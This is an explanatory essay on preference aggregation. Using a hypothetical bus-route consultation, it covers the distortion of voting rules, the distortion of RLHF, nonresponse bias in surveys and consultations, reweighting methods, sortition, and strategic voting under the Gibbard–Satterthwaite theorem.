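The time people take to answer may add information, because they tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes a way to recover a population's average preference from anonymous answers and response times. The method assumes that everybody needs the same amount of evidence before answering. That is a strong assumption for a consultation form, because a resident who stops to answer the door would look indifferent.

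### How bad can a rule be?

Another line of research accepts that rankings leave out intensity and asks how much welfare a voting rule can lose as a result. If the council builds A, the best available total is 49.75 ÷ 22 = 2.26 times the total it achieves. The distortion of a rule is the largest value this ratio can take:

distortion(f) = the largest possible value of (highest total utility of any option) ÷ (total utility of the option f picks).

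The maximum covers every set of ballots and all the utilities that could have produced them. If the rule uses a lottery, the denominator is the expected total. We have to limit the utilities, because otherwise one person with an enormous hidden utility could make the ratio arbitrarily large. The usual assumption is that each person's utilities add up to 1, as they do in the bus town.

For the bus town's ballots alone, the worst cases are as follows. Utilities are in the order A, B, C.

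| Council's choice | Each daytime rider | Each night worker | Best total ÷ chosen total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 1 | 63.3 ÷ 18.3 = 3.45 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 55 ÷ 0, no limit |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 70 ÷ 15 = 4.67 |
| Coin toss between A and C | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 50 ÷ 25 = 2 |

A council that knew only the rankings and wanted to limit its worst mistake would therefore choose A over B or C, even though A has the lowest true total. The compromise, B, is the riskiest choice, because it may be a plan that nobody wants much. Tossing a coin between A and C gives a better guarantee than any single plan.

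The guarantees get weaker as the number of options, m, grows. The rule that picks the option with the most first places has a distortion of at most m². *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) sketches the proof. With n voters, the winner has at least n/m first places. A person's favourite must be worth at least 1/m to them, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, which is m² times that minimum. No rule without a lottery can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The Borda count's distortion has no limit, since it can pick an option like B.

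With a lottery, the best possible distortion grows only with the square root of m. Boutilier and colleagues prove that it cannot grow more slowly. Suppose 1,000 residents face 100 options and fall into ten groups of 100, each with its own favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of the ten favourites a chance of 10% or less. Suppose each member of the group behind that favourite has a utility of 1 for it and 0 for everything else, while the other 900 residents have a utility of 0.01 for every option. That favourite is worth 100 + 9 = 109, and every other option is worth 9. The lottery is worth at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19 on average, so the distortion is at least 109 / 19, or about 5.7.

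Boutilier and colleagues found a lottery that comes very close to this limit, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives one that matches the limit up to a constant factor. The second lottery picks an option completely at random half the time. This protects against the worst case, but a council would struggle to defend it to residents.

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where the utility scale starts. If every resident got one extra unit of utility from having any bus service at all, the totals would be 122 for A and 149.75 for C, and the ratio would fall from 2.26 to 1.23. The town would still lose 27.75 units by building A, so a low distortion doesn't prove that little is at stake.

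### When preferences come from distances

The guarantees are much better if preferences reflect distances. In this version, called metric distortion, people and options are points in a space, which may be a map or a range of political opinion. The farther an option is from a person, the worse it is for them. Everybody ranks the options from nearest to farthest, and the best option has the smallest total distance from everyone. The triangle inequality limits how much people can disagree, because going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

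Suppose the bus town's ballots arose this way, and let D be the distance between A and C. Each of the 55 riders is at least as close to A as to C, so each is at least D/2 away from C. The town's total distance from C is therefore at least 55 × D/2 = 27.5D. Choosing A instead increases no rider's distance and adds at most D for each of the 45 night workers, so the total rises by at most 45D. The total distance from A is therefore at most 1 + 45/27.5 ≈ 2.64 times the total distance from C, whatever the individual distances are.

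No rule without a lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3 in general. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between two options a distance of 1 apart, and the rule picks a. The 50 voters who prefer b may be located at b, while the 50 who prefer a are halfway between the two. The voters' total distance to a is then 50 + 25 = 75, three times their total distance to b, which is 25.

Researchers proved in 2020 that some rule always achieves 3. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) describes a simple rule with this guarantee, called Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option with any points wins. In the bus town, A starts with 55 points and C with 45. The night workers take 45 points from A, and 45 of the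 riders take all of C's. The other ten riders can only take A's remaining points, so A wins.

Tossing a coin in the example with 100 voters gives an average cost of 50, twice that of the best option. A lottery can therefore do better than 3 there, but researchers took years to find one that does better by a constant amount in every election. A rule from 2024 achieved 2.753. In August 2026 Ye reached 2.5 by mixing two lotteries equally, one based on pairwise comparisons between options and the other on first places and vetoes. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) then lowered the figure to 2.1248, and the main ideas for its analysis came from the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No lottery can do better than about 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains.

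These lotteries may give a chance to many options, including some that most people find unacceptable, which makes them hard to explain and audit. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove that a lottery over two options can always achieve a distortion below 3. The guaranteed improvement is tiny in general, but they give a practical formula for elections with a popular option. If a share r of voters puts the same option first, the distortion is at most 3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²). For the bus town, where r is 0.55, their lottery gives A a 73% chance and C a 27% chance, and its distortion is at most 2.20.

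This applies to a real town only if its residents' preferences behave like distances. If one person is close to two options, a second person who is close to one of them can't be far from the other option. That may hold for where to put a library, but it fails if a nurse values both a night bus and a swimming pool while a retired neighbour loves the pool and has no use for the bus. Cai and colleagues defend the assumption on other grounds. They argue that because the distances are unknown, a good rule has to do well for every possible set of distances, which suggests that it won't behave unreasonably.

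### Noisy comparisons from people who differ

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, combine distortion with random utility models. In their main setting each person has utilities between 0 and 1, makes one comparison according to the Bradley–Terry model and remains anonymous. Everybody has the same β. Even with unlimited respondents, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

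(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and almost exactly 5 for β = 10. Unlike the earlier bounds for utilities, it doesn't grow with the number of options, because people's slips give some information about how strongly they care, which rankings leave out.

The proof of the limit uses a population whose answers reveal nothing about which option is best. With β = 5, suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have a utility of 1 for one special option and 0 for all the others. The remaining 9,900 have a utility of 0 for the special option and about 0.004 for each of the others. Every comparison then comes out even, because the 100 almost always choose the special option, which exactly offsets the slight preference of the 9,900 for the others. The special option has a total utility of 100, which is 2.53 times the total for each of the others (about 39.5). If there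 are many options, a rule that can only guess will almost certainly miss the special one.

The loss arises because the probability of a choice can't exceed 100%. A gap of 1 already raises the probability of choosing the better option to 99.3%, so a stronger preference would barely change the answers. Per unit of utility, tiny gaps shift this probability about two and a half times as much as a gap of 1 does.

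Maximal lotteries give the best possible guarantee. This rule picks an option, or a mixture of options, that no other option beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. The Borda count has a worse guarantee, with a distortion of at least about β and at most of the order of β² for large β.

Gölz and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting chatbots to people's judgments. RLHF fits one Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons, then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers while staying close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that the requirement to stay close can make the distortion grow exponentially with β.

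Suppose a council must choose between two modest bus plans, but nearly every question compares one of them with a free all-night tram that the council can't afford. The fitted scores then mainly reflect how often people prefer each plan to the tram. If a tiny minority likes the first plan better than the tram, that plan can outscore the second, even though the great majority slightly prefers the second. This error would be harmless if the council could build the tram, which scores highest, but it leads the council to the wrong bus plan.

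In 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss is not inherent to RLHF but comes from a mismatch between the answers being compared and those the chatbot originally gave. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly with β times a measure of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They conclude that RLHF is a decent way to maximise average utility.

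The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gölz and colleagues let the comparisons and the original behaviour differ without limit, and left open the case where the two match. Both papers find that some loss proportional to β is unavoidable. A council can reduce the part of this loss they disagree about by asking people to compare only options it could actually choose, but it can do nothing about both papers' assumption that everyone answers with the same β.

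### Ballots for budgets

A council could also change the ballot format. The format matters most when residents vote on how to spend a budget, because they have to consider what projects cost as well as how good they are. Suppose the bus town has £100,000 to spend on either a night bus pilot, which costs all of it, or four shelters at £25,000 each. A resident with a utility of 0.40 for the pilot and 0.15 for each shelter would fill in each format differently.

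| Format | What the voter does | This resident's ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by value | Orders the projects by how good they are | Pilot first, then the shelters |
| Ranking by value for money | Orders them by utility per pound | Shelters first, then the pilot |
| Approval | Ticks every acceptable project | Perhaps all five |
| Threshold approval | Ticks every project worth at least a stated amount, such as 0.3 | Pilot |
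| Knapsack | Chooses a set of projects that fits the budget | Four shelters |

The four shelters together are worth 0.60 to this resident, more than the pilot. The knapsack ballot and the ranking by value for money favor the shelters, while the ranking by value and the threshold ballot favor the pilot. None of the five ballots shows how much more the resident values the shelters.

Anshelevich and colleagues report that researchers have proved tight bounds on distortion for knapsack votes, both kinds of ranking and threshold approval. The case where every project costs the whole budget shows why the bounds differ. The town can then fund only one project, so a ranking by value for money is the same as a ranking by value. A knapsack ballot names a single project, which gives even less information than a ranking. The earlier limits therefore apply to all three formats, and no rule that uses these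 ballots can guarantee a distortion that grows more slowly than m² without a lottery, or than √m with one.

Approval ballots have a different weakness, because voters decide for themselves what counts as acceptable. If every resident in the bus town ticks two plans, B gets 100 votes and wins, whether residents think their second choice is nearly as good as their first or only better than nothing.

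Threshold approval collects cardinal information, so the limits on rankings don't apply to it, but a single threshold can mislead. With a threshold of 0.3, the riders tick A and B, and the night workers tick C, so C loses by 45 votes to 55. With a threshold of 0.5, the riders tick nothing and C wins.

The council can avoid this by printing a different threshold on each form, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A resident with a utility of 0.80 for C then has an 80% chance of getting a threshold low enough to tick it. The expected number of ticks for each plan equals its total utility, which is 22 for A, 28.25 for B and 49.75 for C. Even with 100 forms, C's expected lead over A is about seven times its standard deviation, so chance would almost never reverse it. Gölz and colleagues recount a similar, older observation that if people voted for each option with a probability equal to its utility,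 the number of votes would estimate total utility without bias.

A question like "is this plan worth at least 0.37 to you?" is harder to answer, because the voter implicitly has to put a number on the plan's value. It also encourages exaggeration, which a later section discusses. Rankings avoid numbers but become laborious when the list is long. A voter who ranked all 64 projects in Wieliczka's vote would have had to settle the order of 2,016 pairs, whereas an approval ballot requires at most 64 decisions. A knapsack ballot doesn't require the voter to give numbers either, but the voter has to keep adding up costs and may have to give up a favourite to stay within the budget.

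### Are the worst cases rare?

One can object that real voters are nothing like the ones in these proofs. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. Gölz and colleagues think it leads to odd advice, since it gives the Borda count infinite distortion and favours counting first places, a rule few voting experts defend.

The Borda count looks much better on average. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if every utility is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, no rule based on rankings achieves a higher expected total utility. With three options, a person's first choice is then worth 0.75 on average, the second 0.50 and the third 0.25, which are equally spaced like Borda points. In experiments with simulated voters and a real data set, Boutilier and colleagues also find very low average distortion for the Borda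 count and for scoring rules fitted to data.

A recent experiment with real tastes also produced small losses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and used other ratings to measure welfare. A method based on maximal lotteries, which gives everyone the same coffee or the same mixture, had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group did worst. Taking people's groups into account reduced this to 1.08. The first figure is closer to a town's situation, because a town has to run one bus plan for everybody.

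These results make the largest bounds seem unlikely to be reached, but they are weak evidence about a town where the minority has more at stake. The proof in favour of the Borda count assumes that how strongly people feel is unrelated to which option they prefer. In the bus town the two are closely connected. Even points fitted to the town's own data would fail. Averaged over all 100 residents, a first choice is worth 0.58, a second 0.28 and a third 0.14. With these values as points, A gets 38.1, C 33.7 and B 28.3. A still wins because the averages don't reflect how much further apart first and last place are for a night worker than for a rider.

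The bus town example is plausible because many public services have a majority with mild preferences and a minority that depends on the service. Oregon's Medicaid patients were in a similar position when other Oregonians discussed which treatments to cover. People choosing a coffee have less to lose, since nobody depends on a particular roast.

A council that suspects such a pattern can add a small survey to the vote. It could choose ten people at random from those who ranked A first and ten from those who ranked C first, and ask these 20 how much each plan would matter to them. If their answers were honest and used the same scale, the council could multiply the first group's averages by 55 and the second group's by 45. That would probably reveal a gap as large as the one between 22 and 49.75, and the other 80 residents would only have to rank three plans.

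## What if the people who respond differ from the people affected?

So far everyone in the bus town has returned a ballot, but in a real consultation almost no one responds. *Local plans need more and better engagement*, by the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), reports response rates from across the UK for consultations on local plans, which shape where homes, shops and schools go. The average response was 0.56% of the area's population, and half of the areas had 0.33% or less.

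A small share of residents is enough to estimate support for a plan if they are chosen at random. In a district of 100,000 people, a random 0.56% is 560 people, which gives an estimate to within about 4 percentage points. But people choose for themselves whether to respond to a consultation, and researchers have measured how those who do differ from their neighbours.

### Who takes part

Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. They recorded everyone who spoke about a proposal to build more than one home, and found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the state's voter records. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used speech recognition and a language model to transcribe more than 25,000 council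 meetings in 115 Californian cities and identify the speakers. They matched over 100,000 of the speakers to voter records.

| | Boston area, speakers | Boston area, others | California, speakers | California, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| White, non-Hispanic | no data | no data | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 78% | 61% | 74% | 70% |

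The "others" in the table are registered voters who did not speak. The exception is the Boston homeowner figures, which compare 85 speakers in one town with that town's population. Since voters tend to be older and whiter than residents as a whole, the gap between speakers and everyone affected is probably wider than the table shows.

The pattern in Britain is similar. The Law Gazette reports that the think tank Demos found 56% of homeowners and 29% of renters had engaged with the planning process. Portsmouth City Council received 1,100 responses to one consultation, with 1% from people aged 16 to 24 and 76% from people aged 45 or over. The people at Oregon's meetings, in the lung exercise and at Boston's school protests were unrepresentative too. People also choose whether to vote in participatory budgets, so the Method of Equal Shares could divide Wieliczka's money fairly only among the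 6,586 people who voted.

These gaps distort a result only if the people who stay away would have given different answers. In the Boston area, 15% of comments supported the proposed housing and 63% opposed it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places voted to keep a state law that promotes affordable housing. The two levels of support are not quite comparable, because people can favour affordable housing in general and still object to a block of flats next door. But the difference of about 40 points is large, and correcting for age and sex would not have removed it, because among the people who spoke, age did not predict opposition and women were if anything less likely than men to voice support.

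Making it easier to take part may not help much either. During the pandemic, most of the Californian cities let residents speak at meetings by video or telephone, and 61 of them later stopped, at different times. Martin and Venugopal compared these cities and found that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who they were.

### Why more responses do not cure the bias

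Suppose a council wants to know the average answer in a population, and a share *f* of the population responds. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the respondents' average minus the true average. σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the whole population, a measure of their spread. ρ is the correlation, across that population, between a person's answer and whether they respond. It is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to respond.

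To prove the formula, let R be 1 for everyone who responds and 0 for everyone else. The respondents' average is the population average of R × answer, divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of R and the answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. Because this is algebra, it holds however people came to respond, as long as they answer truthfully.

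Suppose half of the district's 100,000 people support a plan, but opponents are three times as likely to respond. Of the 560 responses, 420 oppose the plan and 140 support it, so support appears to be 25%. Here √((1 − f)/f) is about 13.3 and σ is 0.5, so ρ is only −0.0375. ρ is this small because few people on either side respond, but it still produces an error of 25 points.

Now suppose a publicity campaign triples the number of responses to 1,680, and opponents are still three times as likely to respond. Support still appears to be 25%, but the usual margin of error, which allows only for chance, shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.1. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The campaign would bring the estimate closer to actual support only if it reached supporters who had not responded in particular, or persuaded nearly everyone to respond.

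A random sample of roughly f ÷ ((1 − f)ρ²) people would be as accurate as the responses. For the district's 560 responses, that is four people. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between answering an election survey in 2016 and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, responses from 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

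The same correlation matters more in a larger population. The error is about ρ√N times what we would expect from a random sample of the same size, where ρ is the correlation and N is the number of people in the population. With a correlation of 0.005, the error would be half that of a random sample in a town of 10,000, where nobody would notice it, but about 35 times that of a random sample in a country of 50 million.

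### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Public bodies can rarely calculate ρ for a consultation because they don't know the true answer. It could be calculated for surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

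| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4 points too high |

In April, the Delphi-Facebook survey was less accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been. The official count may itself be wrong, but when Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming an error of 5 or 10%, the error did not explain the gap. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar result from India, where a survey with about 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with about 2,700.

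All three American surveys used weights to correct for who responded. Delphi-Facebook weighted by age and gender but not education, and people without a degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The missing education weights cannot fully explain the error, because the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points.

Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and lends tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of this panel by age and gender only, as Delphi-Facebook did, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Delphi-Facebook's own estimate at the time. But a small sample does not guarantee accuracy, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that the researchers checked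 also missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, agrees that a large sample doesn't solve every problem but argues that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. A survey that is always 10 points too high could still track a trend. That is right in principle, but the errors in the two large surveys grew between January and May, so the surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

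Elections provide another check. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 election. The organisers had selected respondents to match the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but the survey still underestimated Trump's share of the vote, typically by 13 points in a state, and by 12 when Chooi counted only respondents recorded as having voted. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22.

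Chooi then corrected the 2024 figures with the average correlation from the 2016 survey, and the typical error fell to 5 points. A public body that runs the same consultation every year could make a similar correction if it occasionally compared the results with a good random survey. The correction worked in 2024 because the bias was about the same as in 2016, which nobody could have known beforehand.

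### Reweighting the bus town

Reweighting means counting some responses more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. In the simplest method, post-stratification, the council divides residents into groups whose sizes it knows and gives each respondent a weight equal to the number of residents in their group divided by the number of respondents in that group.

Suppose 44 of the bus town's 55 daytime riders respond, but only 5 of its 45 night workers do. Each daytime rider's response then gets a weight of 55/44 = 1.25, and each night worker's response gets a weight of 45/5 = 9.

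| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the 49 responses | 17.6 | 16.4 | 15 |
| Total after reweighting | 22 | 28.25 | 49.75 |
| True total if the silent night workers differ | 38 | 36.25 | 25.75 |

A ranks first in the unweighted responses. Reweighting recovers the totals for the whole town and moves C to first place, which is correct if the night workers who responded are typical of night workers in the town.

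This correction reduces precision because so much depends on five people. With unequal weights, *n* responses carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + CV²) equally weighted ones, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Here CV² is 1.32, so the 49 responses carry about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones. If one of the five misread the form, the council would count the mistake nine times.

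More responses from night workers would solve that problem, but reweighting also assumes that the people who respond resemble those in their group who don't. Suppose the five who responded are hospital staff with no other way home, while the other 40 get lifts from colleagues and mostly want buses for daytime shopping. If those 40 have utilities of 0.40 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.20 for C, the true totals are those in the last row and A is best. Reweighting then leads the council to the wrong plan, although the unweighted responses would have led it to A. The 49 forms are the same whether or not the other 40 resemble the five, so no calculation based on the forms alone can show which is true.

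### Using more information about respondents

The assumption becomes more plausible if the council compares people who are alike in more ways. It could divide night workers by age, neighbourhood and car ownership, but some groups would soon have only one or two responses, or none.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with these small groups. A statistical model predicts the average answer in every group, and where a group has few responses, it moves the prediction towards what the group's traits would suggest. The council then multiplies each prediction by the size of the group and adds the results. Suppose that in a larger town two night workers over 60 respond, with an average utility of 0.50 for plan C, while the model predicts 0.80 for night workers in general. If the variance of answers within groups is four times the variance between groups, the model gives the group's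 own average a weight of 2/(2 + 4), or a third, and estimates 0.70. With 40 responses, the weight would be 40/44 and the estimate 0.53.

This reduces the damage that a few odd responses can do. It still assumes that respondents resemble nonrespondents with the same traits, and it adds the assumption that the model's predictions are reasonable. If nonrespondents in every group care less about night buses than respondents do, the estimates will be wrong in every group.

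Both methods need to know how many people are in each group, usually from a census, and censuses don't ask how often people take the bus. A random survey that asks about such things can fill the gap. Wang, Valliant and Li (2020), in *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference*, describe a way to do this:

1. Combine the volunteers with a random reference survey that recorded the same traits.
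2. Fit a model that predicts from those traits whether a person is one of the volunteers, with each person in the reference survey standing for the number of people they represent.
3. Convert the predictions into estimated rates of taking part, and weight each volunteer by 1 divided by their rate.

For example, suppose 300 frequent bus users and 100 other people respond to a consultation in a town of 10,000. A reference survey suggests that the town has 6,000 frequent users and 4,000 other people. This means 5% of frequent users and 2.5% of the others took part, so each response from a frequent user gets a weight of 20 and each of the other responses gets a weight of 40. The reference survey doesn't need to include questions about the bus plans.

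Wang and colleagues state three assumptions. Among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone takes part must be unrelated to their answer. Everyone must have some chance of taking part, and people must decide separately whether to do so. A consultation can break all three. For example, it can break the second if the council advertises only in English, and the third if a campaign group urges its members to respond. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) replaces part of the calculation with machine learning, which can detect more complicated patterns in who takes part, but it needs the same three assumptions.

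The first assumption is least plausible when people respond because of what they think. In *Two-Phase Sampling Experiment for Propensity Score Estimation in Self-Selected Samples*, Chen and Kim (2014) suggest contacting respondents again to see who drops out. They used this method before the 2012 Iowa caucuses, with a telephone survey in which only 15% of the people contacted had taken part. Suppose 60 supporters and 40 opponents of a night bus respond to a consultation, and a month later 45 of the supporters and 20 of the opponents answer a second request. The odds of answering again are 3 to 1 for supporters and 1 to 1 for opponents. If opinion had the same effect on the odds the first time, and few people responded overall, each opponent who responded should count about three times as much as a supporter. Estimated support then falls from 60% to 60/(60 + 120), or about 33%.

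Chen and Kim drop one assumption but add another, that a person's opinion has the same effect on whether they answer the first request as on whether they answer the second. This may not hold, because people who have already answered once may react differently to a second request than people who ignored the first.

### Choosing participants by lot

A council could also choose whom to ask. One way is sortition, in which a randomly selected panel of citizens makes or advises on a decision. The ancient Athenians used it, and a recent example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose work led to the legalisation of abortion in 2018.

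Inviting people at random removes one kind of self-selection, because they don't have to notice a consultation to be invited. But *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2 to 5% of those invited are willing to serve on a panel. Organisers usually set quotas for traits such as gender and age, then choose volunteers to fill them. A panel can meet its quotas for women and for young people and still have too few young women. In data from a real panel, a commonly used selection method gave some people less than half the chance of being chosen that they would have had in an equal lottery.

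Flanigan and colleagues instead give each volunteer a chance of selection proportional to 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the person accepts an invitation. Suppose a town of 100,000 has equal numbers of daytime riders and night workers and sends out 10,000 letters. If 4% of riders and 1% of night workers accept, the pool contains 200 riders and 50 night workers. For a panel of 40, each rider in the pool gets a 10% chance of selection and each night worker a 40% chance, so the panel has on average 20 of each. Before the letters go out, everyone in town therefore has the same chance of joining the panel, 40 in 100,000. The researchers prove that their method gives everyone nearly equal chances while meeting reasonable quotas, provided that the organisers send enough letters.

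The organisers have to estimate q because they have information about the volunteers but not about the people who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues do this by comparing the volunteers with a public survey of the general population, much as in propensity weighting. Everyone must again have some chance of accepting, and the recorded traits must capture what makes people accept. If only night workers with regular hours can attend, the panel will have the right number of night workers, but they won't be typical of night workers in general. Even a random panel of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a council that wants to measure opinion would need a larger sample.

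### What the silent people could change

Instead of assuming that silent people resemble respondents, the council can calculate what would follow if they did not. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, begin with no assumption about them at all. If a share *r* of the population responds and a share *m* of respondents is in favour, true support lies between

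r × m and r × m + (1 − r).

If 15% of the population responds and 60% of them are in favour, true support could be anywhere from 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%, if every non-respondent is opposed, to 9% + 85% = 94%, if every non-respondent is in favour. More responses narrow this range only if they raise the share of the population that responds.

Dominitz and Manski apply the formula to a *New York Times* poll from the summer of 2024. Its organisers called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 (about 1.4%) took part. The newspaper gave a margin of error of 2.8 points. Their formula gives a margin of about 49 points when it allows for the worst case among people who did not take part.

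The widest bounds allow for all the silent people holding the same view, which is implausible, so they are too wide to guide a decision. They become useful when we narrow them with an assumption that we can defend. In the earlier example, if support among silent people is within 20 percentage points of the 60% among respondents, true support lies between 43% and 77%. We can also calculate the level of support among silent people at which the result would change. The plan has majority support if more than about 48% of them are in favour, and officials can discuss whether that is likely.

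The same calculation applies to the bus town. Suppose the council trusts its data on daytime riders, because 44 of 55 responded, but knows nothing about the 40 night workers who did not respond. Without those 40, A has a total of 22, B has 20.25 and C has 17.75. C has the highest total overall if those 40 value it above A by more than 0.11 on average, and above B by more than 0.06. The five night workers who responded value C above A by 0.80, so the other 40 would have to value the options very differently to keep C from having the highest total. The council could learn more by telephoning ten of the 40, chosen at random, than from another hundred volunteers.

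### When unequal response is fair

The discussion so far treats unequal response as a fault. One can argue that it is a merit, because people with more at stake are more likely to respond and should have more influence.

Suppose each resident's probability of responding equals their stake in the choice between A and C, which is 0.15 for a daytime rider and 0.80 for a night worker. On average, about 8 riders and 36 night workers respond, and a simple count of their preferences gives C a large majority, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted vote did. Reweighting the count to match the population would restore the 55 to 45 majority for A but remove the information about how much each group has at stake.

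There is some evidence that people respond more when they have more at stake. More people speak at Californian council meetings when land use is on the agenda, and Einstein and colleagues argue that people who live near a proposed development have the strongest reasons to attend. But most speakers in California spoke at more than one meeting, which suggests that free time and habit matter too.

The argument works only if responding is about equally hard for everybody. A night worker has to give up sleep to attend a meeting that takes a retired rider half an hour. In the bus town, 80% of riders and 11% of night workers respond, although the night workers who respond have far more at stake. We can't tell from response rates alone why the other 40 night workers didn't respond. They may not care much about night buses, in which case weights of 9 exaggerate the demand for plan C. Or they may have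 been asleep or never heard about the consultation, in which case the weights may be right.

People with small stakes also tend to stay away even when responding is equally hard for everyone, because they don't spend an evening at a meeting to gain almost nothing. Suppose a block of flats would harm each of 40 neighbours by 1 unit of utility and benefit 10,000 other people by 0.01 units each through slightly lower rents. If attending a meeting lowers a person's utility by 0.5 units, all 40 neighbours attend and nobody else does. Everyone at the meeting then opposes a project that brings 100 units of benefit for 40 units of harm. Einstein and colleagues point out that some of the people who would gain most from new housing don't yet live in the town and have no say there.

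If the council also asks for scores, it must not count intensity twice. Suppose again that people respond with a probability equal to their stake, and the council adds up the utilities they report without reweighting. Each person's influence is then, on average, the square of their stake. If a plan would cost 90 people 0.2 each and benefit ten people by 0.8 each, the total harm is 18 and the total benefit is 8. But the council would count, on average, a harm of 90 × 0.2² = 3.6 and a benefit of 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, so it would tend to adopt the plan.

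## What if people answer strategically?

Even if every resident responds, the council can get the wrong result, because people may choose their answers to influence the outcome. Suppose the bus town's council gives each resident one point to spread over the three plans, then adds up the points. If residents were honest, they would give each plan points equal to its utility to them, and C would win. But a daytime rider who wants plan A can help it more by giving it the whole point.

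| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 22 | 28.25 | 49.75 |
| The 55 riders put everything on A | 55 | 9 | 36 |
| Everyone puts everything on their favourite | 55 | 0 | 45 |

If only the riders exaggerate, A wins by 55 to 36. If the night workers exaggerate too, the score is 55 to 45, which is just the number of people in each group. The scores then no longer show how much people care, which is what the council wanted to learn by asking for points.

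A wins once 33 of the 55 riders exaggerate, or 44 if every night worker exaggerates too, because each rider who exaggerates adds 0.60 to A and takes 0.25 from C. People with less at stake have more room to exaggerate. A night worker can add only 0.20 to C, because their honest answer already gives it 0.80.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Asking for rankings instead of points doesn't remove the problem. Under the Borda count, honest rankings give A 110 points, B 100 and C 90. If 11 night workers move B above C, B, which they prefer to A, wins with 111 points. The riders might rank B last to protect A, but their best ballot depends on what everyone else does. If 21 riders do this while the night workers answer honestly, C wins with 111 points, and the riders get the plan they like least.

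A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that such rules hardly exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their theorem, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always picks exactly one winner.
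- At least three options can win.
- No single person always gets their favourite of the options that can win.
- It is strategyproof.

Gibbard's version also covers scores and other kinds of ballot, so the council can't escape by redesigning the form.

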